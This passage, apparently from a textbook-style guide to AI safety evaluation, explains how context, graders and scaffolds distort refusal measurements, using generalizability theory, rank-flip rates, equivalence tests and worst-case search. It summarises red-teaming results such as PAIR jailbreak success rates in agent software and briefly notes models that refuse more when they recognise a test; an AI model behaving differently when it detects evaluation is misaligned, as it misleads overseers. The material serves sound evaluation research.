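Using ten times as many items in the same context raises G only from 0.61 to 0.66, while spreading the same 3,000 calls over ten contexts raises it to 0.93. Even 300 calls over ten contexts give a higher G than 3,000 calls in one. Adding items doesn't reduce the term σ²(mc)/n_c, so with a single context G can't exceed 0.004/(0.004 + 0.002), or 0.67.

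The single-context test with 3,000 items also looks more precise than it is. An evaluator who counts only the error from items and single responses would report a margin of about 2 points instead of 13.

G also predicts how well a ranking would hold up. Suppose the evaluator picks two models at random, tests them, and then repeats the test with fresh contexts and items. If the models' true scores and the errors are normally distributed, the two models keep their order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(G)/π. That is 73% for the single context with 3,000 items and 88% for the ten contexts with 300 items.

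Graders create the same kind of ceiling. Anand analysed 350,000 grades from 0 to 5 that language models gave to other models' answers. On questions from MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, a test with one grader could not exceed a G of 0.60, however many questions it had. That figure includes all nine of the study's graders, among them a deliberately weak one, an outdated one and a duplicate. With only the six current graders, the ceiling was 0.80. When the graders instead chose the better of two answers, the ceiling rose to 0.99, though showing a system's answer first raised its win rate by 8.6 percentage points.

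### Claims about a level of safety

A claim such as "this model refuses at least 60% of harmful requests" doesn't compare models, so effects that all models share no longer cancel out. The *absolute error variance* therefore adds three terms to the relative error:

σ²(c)/n_c + σ²(i)/n_i + σ²(ci)/(n_c · n_i)

These shared effects don't change G. The matching coefficient for absolute claims is the *index of dependability* (NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory*, 2025), which uses the larger error variance.

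Suppose a model refuses 70% of requests, with σ²(c) = 0.003, σ²(i) = 0.03 and σ²(ci) = 0.01. With one context and 300 items, the absolute error variance is about 0.0031, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. The model's true refusal rate could be as low as 59%, so the evaluator can't claim that it refuses at least 60% of requests. Using ten contexts with the same items reduces the margin to about 4 points, which is small enough to support that claim.

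Many safety decisions depend on the level of a model's score rather than its rank among models, and the evaluator can estimate the error in that score by testing the one model across contexts. The evaluator can't separate σ²(c) from σ²(mc) with only one model's scores, but needs only their sum because both terms add to the error.

### Graders that disagree about safety

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied generalizability theory to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which paid Messing's salary for the work. Four models had responded to 36 of the benchmark's prompts. Removing three refusals left 141 items, each made up of a request and one model's response. Three other language models graded every item as safe or unsafe. Messing varied the graders' instructions (five wordings) and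 the randomness of their output (three settings), and ran each combination eight times, for about 50,000 grades.

In the April 2026 version, 43.9% of the variance came from the interaction between item and grader, meaning that graders disagreed about which responses were unsafe, not just about how strict to be. Differences between items contributed about 18%. The wording of the instructions had almost no effect overall, and its interaction with the items contributed about 4%.

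Stronger graders did not agree more. On a subset of 24 items, the item-by-grader share of score variance was 23.8% for the original three graders and 60.6% for three leading commercial models. Part of the increase in this share could come from smaller variance elsewhere, but the result does not suggest that the original graders disagreed because they were weak.

Most evaluations use one grader with one set of instructions and calculate the standard error only from the variation between items. Messing did this for each of the 45 combinations of grader, wording and randomness setting. On average, the standard error was 43% smaller than one that included the other sources of variance. The resulting 95% intervals contained the average over all combinations for only 80% of the combinations, compared with 93% for the corrected intervals. In another experiment, on pairs of chatbot answers, the uncorrected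 intervals contained the target less often as the sample grew, because they narrowed around one grader's average. With 2,000 pairs, they contained it only 78% of the time.

Another version of the paper attributes 43.8% of the variance in the safety data to differences in the graders' overall strictness and 16.7% to the item-by-grader interaction. The figures differ because this version splits the variance of the average score over all 141 items, while the first splits the variance of single grades. Disagreements about particular responses mostly average out over 141 items, but a strict grader is strict on all of them. Strictness therefore matters more when an evaluator reports an overall safety rate, while disagreements about particular responses matter most when judging whether a single response is safe.

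The five wordings were paraphrases of the instructions to the graders. The tested models had already written their responses and never saw them, so the result about wording does not show that prompts hardly matter in safety tests. The experiment also did not place an article before a request or change the request's length, so it provides no estimate of σ²(c) or σ²(mc) for the tested models.

Another of Messing's analyses comes closer to such an estimate. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on command-line tasks, and its data include 17 models in six scaffolds. The interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, not far below the 4.5 points in the invented example. The leaderboard's own intervals count only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When variation between scaffolds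 was included, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### A coefficient that could be almost anything

Gringras calculated G for the scaffold experiment described earlier. The composite score was each model's average over four benchmarks and four set-ups (no scaffold and the three scaffolds). The analysis covered five models because Gemini lacked valid results on one benchmark. G was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

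The formula for repeated rankings implies that two randomly chosen models would keep their order in a new test of the same kind 50% of the time if G is 0, 58% if it is 0.251 and 84% if it is 0.879. The composite could therefore rank models no better than chance, or fairly well. Gringras concludes that the data don't support using a single composite score to decide whether to release a model. That is reasonable if whoever wants to use the score must first show that it is reliable, but the interval doesn't show that the composite is unreliable.

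Other ways of analysing the data don't narrow down the estimate. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised it to 0.58, using the data before exclusions lowered it to 0, and a method that could keep Gemini gave 0.37. All three intervals included zero. The interaction between model and benchmark was the largest source of variance, accounting for about 59%, so which model looks safest depends heavily on what the benchmark tests. With 8 set-ups and 12 benchmarks, G would be expected to rise only to 0.51.

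G can be low even when each model's score is precise. If five models were equally safe, σ²(m) and therefore G would be zero, even if the test measured each model's refusal rate to within one percentage point. A company that only needs to know whether its model clears a fixed threshold should look at the absolute error instead.

### The trouble with few models

The interval is wide mainly because five models are too few to show how much models in general differ. If the values are normally distributed, a variance estimated from five of them has a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 8 times the estimate, even with no measurement error. The bootstrap that produced the interval resampled the models with replacement, and a resample of five contains only about 3.4 different models on average.

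A larger set of models helps less than one might hope. Anand's 42 systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each, and systems that share a model aren't independent. The interval for the variance between systems was still wider than the estimate. The interval for the smallest detectable difference was only about ±7%, because that calculation uses the error variance rather than σ²(m). Anand therefore recommends reporting the detectable difference first. It corresponds to the margin in the table of designs, and readers can use it directly.

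G also depends on which models are compared. In the invented example, adding a very unsafe model would raise σ²(m), and therefore G, without making the test any better at separating the other models. Restricting the comparison to similar models would lower both. If σ²(m) fell from 0.004 to 0.002, the ceiling on G for a single context would drop from 0.67 to 0.50. A published G is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the models compared.

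### Which contexts the sample represents

The formula for G treats the contexts in the test as a random sample from some larger population, but evaluators rarely choose contexts at random. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for instance, treats three prompting styles as a sample of all the commonly used ones. Three hand-picked styles may not be typical of that population, and the variance calculation can't show whether they are.

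The share of score variance attributed to prompt wording can depend on which prompts are included. In an analysis of MMLU exam questions, Messing varied the prompts given to the tested models. Across four wordings, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded it because it changed the answer format. Including it and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. The exclusion is sensible for a claim about well-written prompts, but not for a claim about prompts that hurried users write. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, describes defining an acceptable prompt as a substantive decision, not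 a technical one.

Sometimes the claim covers only the contexts in the test. The Council of Europe's *Generalizability Theory* distinguishes between *random* conditions, which stand for a larger population, and *fixed* ones, which stand only for themselves. If a product always uses the same template, that template is fixed, and a model's particular reaction to it is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. In the invented example with one context and 300 items, σ²(mc) then moves from the error to the signal, and G becomes

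(0.004 + 0.002)/(0.006 + 0.00057) = 0.91

The same data gave 0.61 when the context was treated as a sample from a larger population of contexts. An evaluator who reports 0.91 and lets readers apply the scores to other contexts overstates the evidence.

Sampling many contexts also can't remove an influence that they all share. If every context in the sample looks artificial, and some models refuse more when they recognize a test, those models will refuse more in every context. The calculation then counts the extra refusals as real differences between models, which raises G.

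### Yes/no scores and rare failures

Refusals are yes/no outcomes, so their variance depends on how often they occur. If a model refuses a request with probability p, its variance from run to run is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% but only about 0.01 at 99%. The variance components therefore change with the overall refusal rate, and estimates from a difficult test may not apply to an easy one. The four variances in the invented example add up to 0.176, which is impossible on a test where models refuse 90% of requests, because the total variance there is only 0.09.

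Analysts can work with log-odds instead, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. The step from 98% to 99% is then about 18 times as large as the step from 50% to 51%. In the AILuminate data, where graders rated 94% of the responses safe, the item-by-grader share of the variation rose from 44% to 87% when Messing switched to log-odds. Item-by-grader disagreement was the largest source on both scales, but its share depends on the scale as well as on the graders.

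Yes/no scores also make important effects look small. Suppose half the responses in a test come from a context that lowers refusals from 80% to 70%. The variance due to context is 0.0025 and the total is 0.1875, so context explains only 1.3% of the variance. In Gringras's data, the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, yet DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA differed by 47.5 points between scaffolds.

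Variance components are averages too, so they can hide a rare failure. If one context in 50 lowers one model's refusal rate by 60 points and has no effect on the other nine models, that model's average refusal rate falls by only 1.2 points, and σ²(mc) rises by roughly 0.0007. A test that draws ten contexts at random has an 82% chance of missing the dangerous one, in which case neither G nor the margin of error would reflect the failure.

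## Judging which conclusions survive

Six kinds of conclusion depend on context in different ways: an average level, a pass at a threshold, a ranking of two models, a change between versions, a prediction about one request, and a claim that a dangerous behaviour or ability is absent. For example, a single context that sharply lowers a model's refusals hardly changes its average score, but it can refute a claim that the model never helps with fraud.

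### Two models in eight contexts

In an invented example, two models receive the same harmful requests in eight contexts. One context is empty, and each of the other seven contains a different irrelevant text. Each model's refusal rate in each context is based on enough responses to make random error negligible.

| Context | 1 (empty) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
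| Model A | 96% | 94% | 93% | 91% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 76% | 89.0% |
| Model B | 92% | 91% | 92% | 90% | 91% | 90% | 89% | 89% | 90.5% |

The results can support calling either model safer, depending on how they are compared. A leads by 4 points with the empty context, but B leads by 1.5 points on average. Each model scores higher in four contexts. If a model needs at least 90% to pass, A passes in five contexts and B in six. A's lowest score is 76%, and B's is 89%.

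### An average level

A's average of 89% gives each of the eight contexts equal weight, which real users are unlikely to do. In the seven contexts with added text, A averages 88.0% and B 90.3%. Suppose a share w of harmful requests arrives with no added text, and the rest are spread evenly over the other seven contexts. The overall refusal rates are then

A: 96w + 88.0(1 − w)

B: 92w + 90.3(1 − w)

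These are equal when w is about 0.36. If more than 36% of requests arrive bare, A refuses more often overall, and otherwise B does. More testing in the same eight contexts can't settle which model has the higher average. The evaluator needs information about how people use the product.

The average also needs a margin of error that includes the variation between contexts. If the eight contexts were a random sample of those in use, the 95% margin would be about 5 points for A and 1 point for B. An evaluator could therefore state B's level fairly precisely, but not A's.

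Irrelevant text often changes average scores on capability tests very little. Zhang and colleagues tested 32 combinations of model and benchmark, and nonsense words moved the average by less than 1 point in 21 of them. The largest fall was 5.9 points, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on short factual questions. Average refusal rates look less dependable. In the padding experiment by Hadeliya and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose sharply up to 200,000 tokens but were lower at 800,000, so extending the trend from the shorter lengths would have given a wrong prediction for the longest.

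### A pass at a threshold

Whether a verdict survives depends on both how much the scores vary and how far they are from the threshold. Model B's refusal rate varies by only 3 points, yet B passes in some contexts and fails in others because its scores straddle the 90% threshold. With a threshold of 85%, B would pass in all eight contexts and A in six.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, measured how often a change of test settings reverses a verdict. If a model passes in a share p of n settings, the chance that two settings picked at random disagree is

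2n/(n − 1) × p(1 − p)

The probability that two random settings give different verdicts is 16/7 × 5/8 × 3/8 = 0.54 for model A and 0.43 for model B. The researchers tested small open models in up to 48 settings per benchmark. Mistral-7B's score on TruthfulQA ranged from 37.3% to 69.5%. With a threshold of 50%, it passed in exactly half of the settings, so two random settings would disagree 51% of the time. With a threshold of 70%, it failed in all 48, so the verdict was stable even though the score varied by 32 points.

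A pass is therefore convincing when even the lower end of the model's range, allowing for untested contexts, clears the threshold. Evaluators must also specify whether the threshold applies to the average or to every context. Model B passes and A fails if the average must reach 90%, but both fail if every context must.

Ranking systems by pass rate instead of average score can also change their order. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday digital work, counts a task as passed only if its overall score is at least 85% and no part of the work falls below a minimum. One of its 19 systems, GPT-6 Sol running in the Qwen Code software, ranked seventeenth by average score but eighth by pass rate. Changing the 85% cutoff mattered less, and the ranking became noticeably less stable only at 95%, which few attempts reached.

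### A ranking of two models

Model B leads model A by an average of 1.5 points, but the difference ranges from 4 points in A's favour to 13 in B's. Treating the contexts as a random sample gives a 95% interval for the average difference from about 3 points in A's favour to 6 in B's, so the data don't establish which model would refuse more over a wider range of contexts. B's results vary less between contexts, which may matter more to a buyer worried about bad cases.

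Li, Fan and Zhuang summarize such reversals with a *rank-flip rate*. Count the settings in which A scores higher (N₊) and those in which B does (N₋), and divide the smaller count by the total number of settings, N:

rank-flip rate = min(N₊, N₋)/N

It is 0 if one model never loses and 0.5 if each wins half the settings. Models A and B each win 4 of the 8 settings, which gives the maximum of 0.5.

The researchers compared Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B on five benchmarks. They varied the prompt template, the randomness of the output, the number of worked examples and the scoring method. The scoring program either extracted the answer from the model's text or took the option the model gave the highest probability. This produced 612 combinations of model, benchmark and setting. Three models can be ranked in six orders, and the table shows how many of them occurred.

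| Benchmark | What it tests | Settings | Highest rank-flip rate of any pair | Orders that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding misconceptions | 48 | 47.9% | 5 |
| BBQ | Avoiding stereotypes | 48 | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Recognizing hate speech | 48 | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | Avoiding over-refusal | 48 | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 12 | 25.0% | 3 |

On XSTest, the three models appeared in all six possible orders, so someone could have chosen a setting that put any given model first, second or third. One of the six orders appeared only with the most random output setting. On TruthfulQA, changing the scoring method caused some of the reversals. The models ranked in the same order in all 12 settings when only answer probabilities were used, but the highest rank-flip rate was still 36.1% when only written answers were used.

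In a separate comparison, the researchers ran Qwen in three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. Its TruthfulQA scores were 46.0%, 61.7% and 67.7%, a gap of 21.7 points between the lowest and highest. On BBQ, which only two of the packages offered, it scored 68.3% and 91.0%, a gap of 22.7 points. These results show that two evaluators can report the same settings and get very different scores. The gaps don't measure the effect of software alone, because the packages scored different things, such as the probability of a full answer or of its letter, and each drew its own 300 questions.

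These results show that rankings can reverse, but they don't measure how often published rankings are wrong. The researchers compressed three small models to run on consumer hardware, chose the settings by hand, and used one set of about 295 questions per benchmark. The rank-flip rate ignores the size of a lead, so a lead of one question counts as much as a lead of 50. Nearly equal models will therefore appear in many different orders even when the settings have little effect. In a smaller check, larger versions of Qwen and Yi varied much less on XSTest but slightly more on TruthfulQA. None of the settings added an irrelevant passage, so the study supports a general warning about test conditions but doesn't estimate the effect of such passages.

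### Whether the same context makes a comparison fair

One objection is that these distortions don't matter as long as both models take the same test. A long article that makes refusal harder would do so for both models, so the comparison would still be fair. Fixing the context in advance also prevents an evaluator from choosing the setting that favours a preferred model, which is an advantage given the XSTest result.

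The objection is right about any effect that two models share, because subtracting one model's score from the other's removes it. But models often respond differently to the same context. Context 8 lowers A's refusal rate by 20 points and B's by 3, so A looks 4 points better than B when both get the empty context and 13 points worse when both get context 8, even though both comparisons treat the models equally.

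Such differences occur in practice. Map-reduce moved Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 in opposite directions on the same sycophancy questions, and the padding experiment raised GPT-4.1-nano's refusals while lowering Grok 4 Fast's. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested two OpenAI models, each on its own and inside CACTUS, agent software for chemistry. It attacked them with PAIR, an automated method that keeps rewriting a harmful request, and found a complete reversal between the two models.

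| Model | Attacks that succeeded on the model alone | Attacks that succeeded in CACTUS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 36% |

GPT-5.5 was much safer alone, but GPT-5.2 was safer in CACTUS. Each figure comes from a single run of 50 requests, and PAIR adapts its wording to the system it attacks, so the prompts weren't identical. Even so, GPT-5.5's shift from a 54-point lead to a 24-point deficit is too large to dismiss as noise.

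A shared prompt may also suit one model better than another. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks, using a well-known leaderboard's standard prompt and four alternatives. When they gave each model its best prompt, rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On a test of medical calculations, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0% with the standard prompt, but with each model's best prompt, o3 Mini scored 34.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35.3%. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that rankings with default prompts correlated only weakly with rankings with optimized ones.

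But giving each model its best prompt isn't clearly fairer. Aali and colleagues picked the highest of five scores on the test questions themselves, which favours models whose scores vary more. This also changes the question to what a skilled developer could get from each model. Some conclusions survived the change, since o3 Mini still had the highest average over all seven benchmarks.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many safety rankings based on attack success rates compare unlike things or rest on measurements with low validity. Testing two models in the same context helps with the first problem but not the second. A ranking becomes convincing when the same model leads in nearly all of a varied set of contexts, or when the average difference is large compared with how much it varies between contexts.

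### A change between versions

Suppose A and B are the old and new versions of one company's model. A tester who uses only the empty context will report that the update lowered refusals by 4 points, even though it raised them by 13 in context 8. Testing both versions in the same context avoids the NAEP error, where the effect of a new booklet was mistaken for a fall in reading ability, but it doesn't show whether the change holds in other contexts. To find that out, the company has to run both versions in the same sample of contexts and look at the difference in each.

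It also matters whether the claim is about one finished model or the method that produced it. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave two small open models extra training on harmless questions and answers. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. After four passes through the same data, one version of Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%.

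Someone who trained a single version could therefore have misjudged the size of the effect by several points. The direction of the effect was more reliable, because training on either dataset made both models substantially more harmful. A company can test its new model to find out whether it is less safe, but it should repeat the training before attributing the change to the data.

The measure can also misrepresent a change. When the researchers studying science agents put GPT-6 Luna inside the DrugAgent system and sent it harmful requests directly, its explicit refusals fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, but successful harmful answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3%. The researchers counted refusals by searching for key phrases, so an unhelpful reply without such a phrase wasn't counted as a refusal. Gringras found that a keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the five exploratory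 findings in the scaffold study. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) adds that conclusions about the effect of extra training can change with the choice of benchmark and grader. A claim that an update made a model less safe is therefore stronger when harmful answers rise as refusals fall, and when a second benchmark or grader gives the same result.

### A prediction about one request

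A company can't tell from an average of 89% whether the model will refuse the next request for fake reviews. Individual answers can change while the average stays the same, as the nonsense-word experiments showed, and they can change even when the context has no effect or one too small to notice.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, varying only the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. A grader labelled each response as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received different labels on different runs. Some of these changes came from the grader, since two graders agreed on only 89.1% of responses.

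Instability was concentrated in certain subjects. For 89% of the requests about copyrighted text, but none of the 15 about self-harm, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. An evaluator can therefore make more confident predictions about the kinds of requests that the model reliably refuses.

A single response from Llama-3.1-8B matched the most common label for its prompt 92.5% of the time, but about 83% of the model's responses were refusals, so always guessing "refusal" would also have done fairly well. The prompts where that guess fails matter most for a prediction.

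Adding irrelevant text makes a model's answers harder to predict. If a model has answered a question inconsistently before, its answer is somewhat more likely to change, but Zhang and colleagues found that this inconsistency hardly helps predict whether the answer will get better or worse. They also had three language models flag ambiguous questions, but those flags didn't predict the changes. Results from other models don't help much either, because the text changes different models' answers on different questions.

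To predict how a model will respond to a particular request in a particular context, a company has to test that request in that context. Larsen recommends one run when the model always picks its most probable output, three at a low temperature and more at higher ones. A company can do this for a few requests that worry it. For the rest, it can only predict how often the model will let harmful requests through. If users often create contexts like context 8, model A will let through about a quarter of the harmful requests made in them, but the company can't predict which ones.

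### The absence of a behaviour or ability

A claim that a model never does something is the easiest to refute, because one reproducible example is enough. A test without failures gives the claim only limited support. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the standard warning from medicine that zero observed events don't mean zero risk. Under the *rule of three*, if an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. For example, a model that refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test may still comply with up to about 1% of such requests.

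If all 300 requests follow the same article, they are not independent trials with respect to context, because they test only one context. Suppose a test uses eight randomly chosen contexts and the model fails in none of them. Contexts that cause failures could still make up 31% of all contexts, because a sample of eight would miss them all with probability 0.69⁸, or about 5%. To have a 95% chance of including a type of context that makes up 1 in 50 of all contexts, an evaluator needs a random sample of about 150.

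Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's rate of harmful responses is either p or half of p. If a test of n prompts produces no harmful response, the ratio of the probabilities of that result under the two rates is

((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ

If a test of 520 prompts produces no failures, that result is about 14 times as likely under a failure rate of 0.5% as under a rate of 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. The same result is only about 1.3 times as likely under 0.05% as under 0.1%, so it hardly distinguishes those two rates. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not double the odds in favour of a rate half as high. These calculations assume roughly independent trials, so they overstate the evidence from a test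 in which every prompt has the same context.

Kaur's argument also suggests that trying an attack that works mainly on unsafe models is better than adding prompts. In one illustration, an attack would succeed on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. When p is 0.1%, a single failure of that attack is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a harmful response. An evaluator who suspects that long transcripts weaken refusals will therefore learn more by seeking out the worst transcripts than by adding requests to an empty context. However, if an attack succeeds equally often on safe and unsafe models, its failure provides no evidence about which kind is being tested.

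In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a model may behave safely in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information over billions of requests. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then use how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries to forecast what will happen with more. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. But a forecast from bare prompts can't cover a kind of context that was missing from the test.

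To support a claim about behaviour, such as that a model won't help with fraud, an evaluator should look for the contexts in which the model refuses least. For a claim about ability, such as that it can't carry out a dangerous task, the evaluator should look for the contexts in which it performs best, because a poor score after 100 pages of irrelevant text may only mean that the text impaired its performance. Averaging over contexts is wrong for both kinds of claim. Model A's average refusal rate is 89%, but the most relevant result for a claim about its behaviour is its lowest rate, 76%.

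### When one context is enough

Testing in a single fixed context is enough when the claim is about that context. For example, if a product puts the same instructions before every request and clears the history each time, the company doesn't need to know how the model would respond to a request that follows a chapter from a novel.

One context can also be enough to show that a model has an ability. If a model completes a dangerous task after reading a gardening article, and does so again when the evaluator repeats the test, the evaluator can conclude that it has the ability without trying other articles.

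Testing in a fixed context is also a good way to detect changes between versions of a model. A company can run the same short test on every new version and investigate whenever the score moves. A drop of 15 points deserves attention even if nobody knows yet whether it occurs in other contexts. But a steady score doesn't prove that nothing has changed. A test that used only the empty context would miss an update that lowered model A's score in context 8 from 76% to 50%.

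Finally, one context can be enough to rank two models if a pilot has shown that contexts affect them in nearly the same way, or that the gap between them is much larger than any difference in how they respond. The coefficient G can't establish this for a particular pair, because it also depends on which other models took part. The evaluator should check how much the gap between those two models varies across contexts. Later comparisons of the same pair can reasonably use one context if the gap stays between, say, 18 and 22 points in a varied pilot, but not if it changes sign, as it does for A and B.

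## Designing and reporting an evaluation that samples contexts

Suppose the company with the email assistant is about to replace version 3 of its model with version 4. It wants to claim that, in its customers' ordinary work, version 4 declines requests for petty fraud about as often as version 3. Customers' sessions vary widely, so a test in one context can't support that claim. The company needs to test a sample of contexts.

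### The design in eight steps

1. Define the population of contexts from the claim. Here it is every point in the past three months at which a customer gave the assistant an instruction, along with all the emails, attachments and calendar entries the model could read at that moment. A new product has no such record, so its maker might start with sessions from a staff trial and repeat the test after launch.

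2. Draw contexts at random from that population. Customers have to agree to this, and those who agree may differ from those who don't. Someone also has to read each session, because a message in it might make the request harmless. If long sessions are rare but worrying, the company can draw extra ones and correct for it. Suppose they make up 10% of use but half of the sample, and the model declines 80% of harmful requests in them and 92% elsewhere. The average for ordinary use is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 92 = 90.8%, while a plain average over the sample would give 86%.

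3. Keep some contexts the same in every round. An empty context makes the results comparable with published benchmarks, and a fixed set of, say, eight sessions shows changes over time. The old model should take the fixed set again alongside the new one. If the old model's score has moved since the last round by more than chance allows, then the software, the grader or the provider's service has probably changed. The company should keep these sessions private, since published text can end up in training data.

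4. Pair every harmful request with a harmless version in every context, so that a general rise in refusals or a loss of ability shows up.

5. Run a pilot in a few contexts, read the responses, and check the software and the grader. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from government AI institutes, recommends small runs before the full one. It also tells evaluators to adjust their prompts on different data from the data they report. For the same reason, the pilot's contexts should stay out of the final sample.

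6. Use the variances from the pilot to set the numbers of requests and contexts. If scores vary much between contexts, cut the number of requests per context before the number of contexts. Where items have answer options, counterbalance their order.

7. Fix the analysis before the main run, including the weights, the treatment of unclear responses and the result that would stop the release. The Network's guidance describes evaluators drafting the report of results before they start work on the model. A draft with blanks for the numbers leaves little room to choose a flattering analysis later.

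8. Report the average with its margin of error, the spread between contexts and the worst case. Include the score for each context, so that readers whose use differs from the sample can reweight the results.

### Random contexts and the worst context

A random sample of contexts supports claims about typical use but is a poor way to find rare failures. Testing a claim about limits, such as "this assistant never helps with fraud", therefore calls for a deliberate search. The evaluator might start with the session where the model declined least, change its length or subject, and keep any change that lowers refusals further. The resulting contexts can refute the claim, but their average refusal rate does not estimate the rate in typical use.

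A search can be broad or deep. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, another chapter of its textbook on AI measurement, compares two 50-hour plans, one in which 50 testers each spend an hour on many kinds of attack and one in which 5 experts each spend ten hours on one kind. The broad plan covers more of the ways a model could fail, while the deep plan is better at finding weaknesses in models that resist simple attacks. An evaluator who knows little about which contexts are dangerous should probably begin with a broad search.

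The lowest score in a sample is partly due to chance. Suppose a model declines each request with a probability of 90% in all 24 sessions, so that context has no effect. With 40 requests per session, the lowest of the 24 scores will still be about 80% on average. The evaluator should therefore collect new responses in the lowest-scoring context and report the new score.

A worst-case result also depends on how many attempts the search made. According to the Stanford chapter, an attack with a 1% chance of succeeding each time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Similarly, if a request gets through in 2% of contexts, a search through 50 independently sampled contexts has a 64% chance of finding a failure. Two companies with equally safe models may therefore report different worst cases because their searches differed in size.

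Which method to favor depends on the harm. Fake reviews do damage in proportion to their number, so the average matters most. If a single failure would be intolerable, most of the budget should go to the search. The company can do both, as long as it reports the results separately.

### Showing that two versions are about equal

The company's claim is that two versions behave alike, so it needs an *equivalence test* like the one Gringras ran on scaffolds. The evaluator first names a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside it. (The interval is 90% because each end is a separate test with a 5% error rate.)

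Suppose the equivalence margin is 3 points, and a pilot in six contexts finds that version 4 declines 0.5 points less often on average. The difference between the versions has a standard deviation of 4 points across contexts, so the standard error is 4/√6 = 1.6. The 90% interval runs from −3.8 to +2.8 points. The difference isn't significant because the interval includes zero, but the company can't claim equivalence because the interval extends beyond −3. With the same average and standard deviation in 24 contexts, the interval would run from −1.9 to +0.9, which is within the margin, so the company could claim equivalence.

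The company can use the same figures for planning. With 24 contexts, it has roughly a 95% chance of showing equivalence if the versions are truly the same on average, and about a 77% chance if version 4 is 1 point worse. A standard deviation estimated from only six contexts is rough, so the company would be wise to plan for a larger standard deviation.

The margin should be based on the consequences of a difference. If customers make 1,000 fraudulent requests a month, each percentage point means the assistant helps with 10 more frauds. A company that would accept at most 30 more a month should set the margin at 3 points. It has to do so before seeing the results, because afterwards it could choose a margin that lets almost any result pass.

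A margin in percentage points can mislead when refusal rates are very high. A fall from 99% to 96% is 3 points, but it quadruples the number of frauds that get through. The company could instead set the margin on failures, for example by letting them rise by at most a quarter.

Small losses can also add up over repeated updates. If each version declines 2 points less often than the last, each can pass with a large enough sample, but five updates lower the rate by 10 points. The company should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed earlier one.

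### Paying for more contexts with fewer items

Running a whole benchmark in every context is expensive. Many of its items also reveal little, because nearly every model passes or fails them. *Item response theory*, which school testers use to build short tests, estimates how informative each item is. In the version most relevant here, the probability that a model passes an item, for example by declining a harmful request, is

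P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's level of the trait, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates models above and below that difficulty. Suppose the request for fake reviews has b = 0 and a = 2. A model with θ = 1 declines it 88% of the time, and one with θ = 0 declines it half the time.

The information that an item provides about a model is a²P(1 − P). With a = 2, this is 1 when the model passes half the time and 0.08 when it passes 98% of the time. It takes about 13 such easy items to learn as much as from one well-matched item.

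Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied this to 192 models' results on 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks. For the 134 models with complete scores, they looked for a few underlying traits, or factors, that could explain why models do well on some benchmarks and badly on others.

| Factor | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (harmful requests); OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests), in the opposite direction |
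| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

The three factors explained 77% of the variance between models, compared with 47% for a single factor. Statistical criteria disagreed about whether there are two factors or three. The third is doubtful for another reason too. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks graded by searching for set phrases, so they may agree partly because they share a grading method. (Despite its name, this factor has nothing to do with text added to a prompt.)

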